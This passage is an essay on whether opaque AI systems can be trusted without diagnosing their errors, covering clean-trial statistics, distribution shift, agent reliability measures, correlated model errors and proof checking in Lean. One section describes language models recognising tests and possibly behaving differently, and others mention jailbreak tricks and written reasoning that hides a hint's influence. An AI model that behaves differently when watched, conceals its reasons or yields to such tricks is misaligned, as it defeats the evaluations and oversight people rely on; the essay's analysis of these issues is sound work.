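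Hospitals have begun to test AI in the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe a trial in which 80,033 women had their breast scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Without having to explain the network, the researchers found in early results that the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection and that staff had much less work in the AI group.

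But Ratti and Zuchowski argue that methods for testing drugs can't be applied to AI systems unchanged. Besides showing that a molecule works, a trial provides information about the dose, the timing, the patients who benefit and those who should not take it. A doctor compares each new patient with that description. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar description for AI systems, covering the data and equipment behind the system, the measures of its performance, and its intended uses. A hospital could then judge whether its own circumstances are close enough to those described for the results to apply.

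This is a good proposal, but somebody has to decide what to put in the description. For a drug, we know from physiology to list age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. For the supermarket till, no one would have thought of listing red nets. Ratti and Zuchowski themselves note that people usually discover such shortcuts only after the system starts making mistakes.

### Is interpretability needed at all?

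Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want to interpret an algorithm for its own sake. They want to know whether its outputs are justified, whether it discriminates, or what to do when it disagrees with an expert, and they can often find out in other ways. For instance, the researchers who discovered that an American health program underestimated how ill Black patients were compared its scores with medical records and never examined its weights. Krishnan concludes that the supposed black box problem distracts people from the problems they care about.

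One reply is that explanations can still be useful as a means to other ends. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends explanations added after the fact against the criticism that they only approximate what an opaque system does. It argues that even approximate explanations can help users understand how the system behaves, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. The evidence is mixed, since the people who practised with highlighted words in fake hotel reviews only became more suspicious of the system in general. Krishnan is probably right that interpretability is not an end in itself, but people do care about knowing where an error will recur, and the substitutes work poorly when nobody can guess what the failing cases have in common.

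Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the boldest claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen treats an AI system as a tool, so trusting it means expecting it to do a specified job on specified data, which Shen calls a contract. An example would be to detect a certain heart rhythm in at least 95% of the patients at one hospital who have it. The question is then how probable success is, given the evidence:

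P(success on the contract | evidence about behaviour)

Shen borrows Pearl's idea of a ladder to rank how much access a person has to a model. At the bottom, people do not know the model exists. Higher up, they know of it but can run it only in limited ways, then they can run it on anything they like, and at the top they can also understand how it works. Anyone who can run a model at will can test it on the job in question, so they do not need to understand it to trust it. Understanding is not enough for trust either, because people make mistakes when they reason about complicated programs. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users about a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it."

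Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed or help when nobody has specified the job precisely. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis shows that a network recognises chocolate sauce partly by the spoon. A developer who knows this can predict errors on images of spoons without sauce and sauce without spoons. A developer who only ran tests would have to think of including such images to find those errors.

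Shen's argument also assumes that the right test data exist. A bank cannot test a lending program on next year's borrowers, so it has to infer from this year's. Schuster and Boge raise a related objection to relying on tests alone, which is that nobody knows how to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough. Statistical methods can be used to work out how many tests are enough, at least in simple cases.

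### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and each trial is an independent random draw from the cases it will meet. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes three million clean trials. If a single failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials with no further failure. The trials also have to be independent, so asking a model the same thousand questions three thousand times does not count as three million trials.

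In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American traffic then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the actual death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

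Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison is with ordinary drivers in the same cities, including people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars, and is adjusted for the places where Waymo operates. The figures therefore show that the taxis are much safer than typical human drivers there, but not how they compare with a sober driver in a new car or how they would do on icy country roads.

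A track record can be convincing evidence about one kind of harm without being much evidence about a worse one. Serious injuries are common enough for 127 million miles to be good evidence about them, but deaths are too rare. At RAND's average rate, we would expect about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have had a one-in-four chance of causing none.

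The problem is worst for the rarest failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that American aviation authorities aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, a test would need to run for three billion hours without such an error to show that a system meets this target. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or a thousand computers 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, 1993) concludes that testing alone cannot establish that software is this reliable.

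Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams each write a version of the program, with the aircraft following the majority. If two versions failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But people find the same cases difficult. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that two versions do fail independently, engineers would need to observe how often they fail together, which again takes billions of hours. The same objection applies to neural networks, since two tills that learned from the same photographs would probably both rely on the red nets.

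Knowledge of how a system is built can sometimes replace an impossible number of tests. Someone who knows that a program adds up prices does not have to test every order of the items, because the order doesn't affect the total. Shen mentions networks whose design guarantees that the order of their inputs doesn't affect the output. Shen counts such proofs as evidence about behaviour, but they come from understanding the design, and no record of past outputs could provide them.

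### When the mix of cases changes

The calculation for clean trials assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose an X-ray program misreads 0.1% of ordinary images but 20% of those from a new type of scanner. At first, only one image in a thousand comes from such a scanner. Then the hospital buys more of these scanners, and they produce one image in ten.

| Per 100,000 images | Before | After |
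|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| Errors on ordinary images | 100 | 90 |
| Images from the new scanner | 100 | 10,000 |
| Errors on those images | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total error rate | 0.12% | 2.09% |

The error rate has risen seventeenfold although the program has not changed. The old record was accurate, and more data of the same kind would only have confirmed the error rate of 0.12%. The earlier errors would not have stood out either, since five out of six came from ordinary images. Someone who knew that the network was sensitive to the scanner could have monitored scanner purchases. Without that diagnosis, the staff would not know whether to monitor the scanners, the patients' ages, the time of day or something nobody records.

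Ratti and Zuchowski describe a similar case with COVID-19. A program might learn to recognise the disease partly from loss of smell, and then do worse as the virus mutates and that symptom becomes less common. Doctors could anticipate this only if they knew the program relied on that symptom.

The range of cases in a track record matters even when nothing changes over time. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested a network that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it misclassified 97% of the possible poses and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. The network's reliability therefore depends on how often vehicles appear in unusual positions. They almost never do on a normal road, so a driver could be justified in relying on the network there, but it would be least dependable at the scene of an accident.

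### Measuring more than the average

Track records would be more useful if they included more than a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures for AI agents. Besides counting successes, they examine whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small disturbances, and can predict its own failures, as well as how much harm those failures do.

Take two agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success at every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with the formula

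C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of successful attempts at task t. The first agent scores 1, and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36. An employer can learn which 20 tasks to keep away from the first agent, without knowing why it fails at them. There is nothing comparable to learn about the second.

The researchers applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. Over those 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Models often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness where they could. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt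 a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

The results on confidence matter most to users who cannot diagnose an agent's errors. If an agent is less confident when it is wrong, they can check the doubtful outputs and accept the rest. Average confidence matched average success much better in newer models than in older ones. But an agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its reports do not help anyone find the errors. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on a test of customer service. It had not noticeably improved on GAIA, a test of open-ended research tasks, and had become worse in some of the newest models.

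Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, not only the result. An agent may book the right flight but expose a customer's passport number in the process.

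The study covers only two sets of tasks, and another AI model judged the harm. The answer keys can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, a model that was confident in a right answer could look overconfident because the key was wrong. Companies have since released stronger models, which may be more consistent. But the distinction between accuracy and reliability, and the advice that follows from it, do not depend on the particular models. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can be useful to someone who reviews its work but unfit to work alone.

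### A record that belongs to an earlier version

An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as it did a century ago, but developers replace or retrain AI models every few months. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses how this affects users. Update opacity occurs when even expert users cannot explain why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input.

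An update that lowers a program's error rate can still introduce errors that its users don't know to check for. Suppose a program for reading scans made errors in 50 of 1,000 cases, and its replacement makes errors in 40 of the same cases. If the two versions share only 10 errors, the new one has corrected 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. A radiologist who has learned over the years which scans the old version gets wrong will now double-check 40 scans unnecessarily and trust the program on 30 that it gets wrong.

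Updating a model also restarts the count of clean trials, at least in part. A company that replaces its model every three months and wants to show a failure rate below one in a million would need about 33,000 clean trials a day. Results from the previous version are still some evidence if little has changed. But deciding how much to rely on them requires knowing how the update changed the model's behaviour, which is hard to diagnose when the update changes millions of weights.

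Stopping all updates would not solve the problem, because models get worse as the world changes. Ferrario and Hatherley also advise against announcing every change, since users would soon stop reading the notices. They propose thresholds instead. A hospital might hear about an update only if it shifts accuracy for some group of patients by more than an agreed amount, or changes what an on-screen warning means. Developers can also restrict an update so that the model keeps behaving as before where users depend on it. This would help the radiologist if the 30 new errors fell in a group that someone had chosen to measure, but not if they were scattered across all the groups.

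### When a model recognises the test

Software, unlike a bridge, can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, and to reduce pollution fully only during those tests. The cars had an excellent record in the laboratory even though they polluted heavily on the road.

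A language model can do this without being programmed to. Its training text contains many descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often look artificial. The written reasoning of some models has included remarks that they may be in a test.

When a model recognises a test, its results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though it may behave just as well there. A driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the legal limit anyway. Three million clean trials put a limit on how often the model fails in situations it classifies as tests. If it behaves differently in situations it classifies as real, neither those trials nor more of the same kind can show how rare its failures are there.

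Developers can make tests more realistic, or measure how often the model mentions that it may be in one. But models may get better at recognising tests as fast as developers get better at disguising them, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Records of actual use avoid much of this problem, and companies do search them for misbehaviour. Companies learn of a failure this way only after it has happened, though, as Anthropic did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

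## We trust people without understanding their brains. Why not machines?

A hospital checks a new surgeon's training and results, talks to her and lets her operate. It doesn't ask her for three million clean trials, or for an account of what her neurons do when she decides where to cut. In "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines", Pearl reports that some people argue for using deep learning in the same way. They say that we don't understand the brain, but it runs well, so we forgive our ignorance and use human helpers to great advantage. "I buy this argument to some extent," Pearl writes.

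### Brains like our own

Pearl replies that we can forgive our ignorance of other people's brains because they work like ours, which lets us communicate with other people, learn from them, instruct them and motivate them in our own language. He argues that if robots were as opaque as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, we could not hold a meaningful conversation with them, and we would have to retrain them after every slight change in the task or surroundings.

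In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) uses a story to show how much people can find out about each other's errors. An English friend got an American driving licence and borrowed Kearns's car to practise. In San Francisco, he drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Getting his licence in a suburb had not prepared him for city driving. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburb, but now goes with him in the city and corrects his mistakes.

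This is most of a diagnosis, and nobody had to examine the friend's brain to make it. We know that the errors happen on city streets, that they come from learning to drive in a suburb, and that supervised practice can fix them. Anyone who has learned to drive can guess what the friend didn't learn in the suburb, and can ask the friend whether the guess is right.

AlphaGo could only play Go, but language models can hold a conversation, and people can often give them a new task without retraining them. If the supermarket till ran on a language model that accepts pictures, the staff could tell it in writing that oranges now come without nets. OpenAI corrected Codex in a similar way when it added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. Such an instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so somebody has to supply it each time, and the habit may return without it.

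Language models largely meet Pearl's demand for machines we can instruct, but we have less reason to trust their explanations of their errors than a person's. Suppose a nurse says that she gave the wrong dose because two labels look alike. We believe her partly because her brain is similar to ours, so the labels would confuse us too, and we can predict that other nurses will make the same mistake. A language model may write the same sentence because people have often written it after such mistakes. Its explanation could be right, but our own experience of misreading labels is not evidence for it. Tests have also found that when a hint changes a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often doesn't mention the hint.

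### People also misreport their reasons

People's explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their own behaviour, but infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about why people do such things, as an onlooker would. The hint test for language models follows much the same logic as the stocking experiment.

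Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI apply a double standard, because people are also often mistaken about their motives and invent reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that human lenders decide largely in the first few seconds, based on how much they like the applicant. A lender can still give sensible reasons afterwards, and may believe them. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this bothers us so little because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

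Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation, since nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. But a judge meets this duty by stating the facts and rules that counted, and never has to describe the brain processes behind the judgment. The researchers want machines to provide the same kind of explanation. A program that predicts car accidents might list the driver's age, experience and number of trips at night. Its weights would help the driver no more than a scan of the judge's brain would help a defendant.

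Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument after reducing it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The second premise seems weak. The opacity of human decisions harms people too, including applicants who never learn why employers ignored their résumés. The fact that a new system shares an old problem is no reason to stop worrying about the problem, especially if the new system would be easier to fix.

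### The case for a stricter standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for people and machines. Their main example is the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the angle of the aircraft relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. An engineer needs to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster. It is useless to tell the engineer that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down.

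Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour, too, sometimes has to be explained by a physical cause. When a neurological disorder makes a patient swear at strangers, we cite the disorder and not a desire to insult people. But neuroscientists often cannot find such a cause, and brains are hard to change, whereas engineers can examine a program and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for what programs do, so we should hold programs to a higher standard by default. Other considerations can override that default, for example if the standard would prevent a breakthrough. They also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy.

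The Boeing software was ordinary code, which investigators could read. Günther and Kasirzadeh also imagine a network that recognises dogs partly by a combination of pixel values:

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

If these four pixels have the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, the result is 1, but lowering the second value to 1 changes the result to 8. Anyone can do the calculation, but it does not correspond to any reason a person would give, such as "it has four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh call a system like this a proper black box and conclude that we can explain its outputs only by its design.

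That conclusion holds only until somebody finds a better description, as researchers did for the activity that represented Texas inside Claude. Without one, a list of layers and training steps rarely explains a particular error, so developers often can't meet the stricter standard. The argument from control is still convincing, though, because engineers can rerun a failure, change one part and send the repair to every user. A company therefore has less excuse than a surgeon for not looking for the cause.

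### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued the other side in a 2020 social media post. Suppose you have cancer and can choose between two surgeons. One is a black-box AI that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients, and the other is a human who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether you would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

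Most patients would presumably say no. The AI cures ten more people in every hundred, and a ban would leave those people uncured for the sake of an explanation that few of them would ask for. The example is a good argument against banning opaque systems, but it takes the cure rates for granted. A real patient would need to know whether those rates were measured on patients like her, using the current version of the AI.

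The example also leaves out which patients the AI fails to cure. Suppose they are exactly the ten who have an unusually placed artery, and the human surgeon does as well with them as with anyone else. If the hospital discovers this pattern and sends those patients to her, she cures eight of them, and the total rises from 90 to 98. The hospital can do this without knowing what happens inside the network. So patients can prefer the AI surgeon and still have a strong reason to want its failures studied.

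Pearl's essay uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that shows what success rates leave out. Babylonian astronomers predicted events in the sky more accurately than the Greeks but didn't explain them. The Greeks had wild models, with tubes of fire and an Earth on the back of a turtle. Yet Pearl credits their model-making with leading Eratosthenes to calculate the circumference of the Earth, an experiment he thinks would never have occurred to a Babylonian. Similarly, a hospital can use cure rates to choose the better surgeon, but the rates don't show how to improve the operation.

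### Are AI errors stranger than human ones?

People usually make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. Mistakes also become more common when people are tired or distracted. Institutions have adapted to these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards.

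Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that such precautions don't suit language models, because the models' errors are weird. A model may be as likely to state that cabbages eat goats as to make a calculus mistake, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Someone who uses a model for a business plan therefore has to check both that it understands profit and that it won't forget what money is.

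Schneier and Sanders also list errors that resemble human ones. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers in opinion polls. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on people. But in one experiment, models answered dangerous questions when the researchers drew the key word as a picture made of typed symbols, a trick that would not work on people.

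The essay relies on examples, and parts of it now seem too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku invented facts at the edge of its knowledge, about people whose names it recognised but about whom it knew little. Newer agents' average confidence is also much closer to their success rate than older agents' was, although this often doesn't help users pick out the wrong answers. Strange errors are harder to predict than human ones, but they are often easier to spot for anyone who looks. A customer who bought a loaf will notice a coconut on her receipt, but might miss a charge for the wrong kind of bread.

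### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A tired surgeon endangers the patients she operates on that day, while a flaw in an AI surgeon's weights endangers patients at every hospital that uses the same version. Consulting several different models may reduce this risk. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they always fail together, a majority vote is still wrong in 10%.

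*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the errors of real models are from independent. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

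Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong answer attracts people too, so students who get a question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people more directly and found that language models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than human responses.

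Newer models have the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed together on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3% of each test. Even if each model were wrong half the time, all 15 would fail together on only about one question in 33,000 if their errors were independent. The counts are small, but joint failures were far more common than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even when the comparison included only one model from each company.

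A vote can even make the results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 568 questions about future events, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together). Overlapping training text is one likely cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that the number of companies behind a group of models may overstate how diverse the group is.

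These results also count against the idea that AI errors are random, since random errors would seldom coincide. When Kim and colleagues used one model to check others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3%, would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all had used the same model and ranking, the figure would have been 75%. Kim and colleagues mention an argument that applicants may still benefit on average from this uniformity, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose. But an average benefit does little for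 a good applicant whom the models misjudge. A patient who doubts a human surgeon can ask another one, but a second copy of the AI surgeon would probably make the same mistake, and a different model might too.

### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, trusting a machine often just means expecting it to work. Many philosophers use the word more strictly. Few of their accounts of trust have much to do with diagnosing errors, but some require part of that process.

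Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986. As Kearns explains, when things go wrong, we can be disappointed if we merely relied on someone, but we can feel betrayed if we trusted them. Baier's example was the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

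Trust in Baier's sense does not require a diagnosis. We trust friends without knowing what makes them loyal, and sometimes with little evidence that they are. Parents may lend a teenager the car even though they expect some trouble, hoping that their trust will encourage responsible behaviour. But trust does entitle us to an explanation when it is betrayed, and a friend who could not give one would find it hard to regain our trust.

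The ethicist Mark Ryan concluded in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because a program has no feelings towards its users and cannot bear responsibility, and so cannot betray them. On this view, diagnosing a program's errors would not make it trustworthy. Trust belongs with the people and organisations that build and use the program, because they can answer for an error, and they can do so much better if they have found its cause.

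Other philosophers think we can trust objects too. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. Kearns adds that such trust has limits, so its full form is "A trusts B to do X in context C". Kearns trusts the English friend to drive alone in the suburb, but not in San Francisco. This account requires part of a diagnosis, because we need to know the pattern of a system's failures, though not the mechanism behind them, to tell where the context ends and we should start asking questions again.

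In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to a contract, much as Shen does, though the contract may be only implied. People trust a system when they are vulnerable to its mistakes and expect it to keep the contract. Their trust is warranted only if it results from the system's actual ability to keep it. One can test this by changing that ability and seeing whether the trust changes. Suppose a medical chatbot becomes less accurate but keeps its confident tone, and patients trust it as much as before. Their trust was never warranted, because it came from the tone.

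Jacovi and colleagues say warranted trust can come from two sources. People may be able to follow the system's reasoning and find that it matches good human reasoning, or a sound evaluation may show that the system fulfills its contract. Diagnosing errors helps with the first, but the second is enough, so trust does not require diagnosis on their account.

### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that professionals such as soldiers and doctors see themselves as handlers of opaque systems, and treat the systems at first somewhat like working dogs. A handler can't explain how a dog picks out a scent, but knows from training with the dog what it does well and when to hold it back. Wood thinks the change from "user" to "handler" also makes it clear who is responsible for the outcome.

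Wood distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. One weapon might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles but have no safeguards for nearby civilians. Another might have those safeguards and strike less often because of them. The second weapon would score lower on performance and higher on morality, a difference that a single scale of trustworthiness would hide. Trust also depends on the mission, so peacekeepers may distrust a lethal drone that an army at war trusts completely.

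Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good judgment and minimal knowledge of a system can use it responsibly even if they don't fully understand it. In one of their examples, a security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator who reviews the video sees there is no weapon and can prevent harm without finding out why the system was wrong. If the same system controlled an autonomous weapon out of radio range, nobody could intervene.

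The handler proposal therefore lets people trust a system without diagnosing its errors, as long as they notice errors in time and learn roughly when to expect them. That may be harder with AI than with dogs. A handler can recognise hunger, fear and tiredness in a dog because people have them too. A dog's character is also stable from one day to the next, whereas an update may replace a model overnight with one that looks the same but fails in different situations. Practice doesn't always help either, as the experiment with fake hotel reviews showed, although a professional handler would have far more practice than its participants did.

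Wood accepts that the comparison with animals is imperfect and regards it as a starting point, but ultimately wants people to see these systems as collaborators instead of tools. The clear line of responsibility may be the most useful part of the proposal, but it could be unfair. A handler might take the blame for an error they could neither foresee nor stop in time, even if it came from a flaw that only the maker could have found.

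## What should be in place when errors cannot be traced?

When an operator can neither foresee an error nor stop it in time, other people have to catch it, limit the harm, find out afterwards what happened and compensate the victims. They can do much of this without knowing what went on inside the network, but only under certain conditions.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it by multiplying. The check works the same way whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

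The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a far larger example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and is far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

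Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs. A proof in Lean breaks an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The kernel checks every step against these rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Nobody has to know why Claude chose a step to trust the proof, but users do have to rely on the kernel and make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they had in mind.

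In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug.

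Another researcher reduced the disproof to a small example, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report. The kernel is ordinary code, so the engineers could find the missing check and add it. Nobody can repair Claude in this way, but mathematicians who verify its proofs with Lean are relying on a system that people can repair.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He knows of no case where one caught an error that the kernel had missed, and compares using them to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken as well. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two bugs in two different programs. A search with a specialised AI then found more bugs in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one. That weakens Paulson's objection, although these bugs came from a deliberate search and not from a false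 proof that people had believed. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument.

The danger of checking the wrong theorem is more ordinary. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

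A Lean statement that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in natural numbers may look right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume that it did.

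This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's shared library already defined it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean, is harder to judge because about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

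### Which tasks allow this?

Few tasks have a checker like Lean's. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The gap is probably so wide because developers who can check answers automatically can also reward correct ones in training. If so, AI tends to be most capable on tasks where its opacity matters least because its answers can be checked, and its success in mathematics is a poor reason to rely on it elsewhere.

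Software falls somewhere in between. A programmer can test AI-written code, but the tests cover only some of the inputs the code will receive. According to The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, the most troublesome mistakes are damaging ones that are hard to spot, such as hidden security flaws and calculations for a building that collapses in the first storm.

Some answers can't be checked in time, or at all. A doctor may learn only months later that a scan showed a tumour. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. That is a counterfactual question, on the third level of Pearl's ladder of causation.

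Even then, a partial check can be useful. The supermarket till has a scale, so if every coconut in the shop weighs more than 500 grams and the item weighs 400, the till can alert staff instead of charging for a coconut. This check would have caught the misread loaf, but not a grapefruit misread as a large orange of the same weight.

### Limiting the damage

People who cannot check every output can still restrict what a wrong one does. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, with a limit of £20,000 a day that the agent cannot change, and the accounts staff compare payments with invoices every three days. Then

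largest loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

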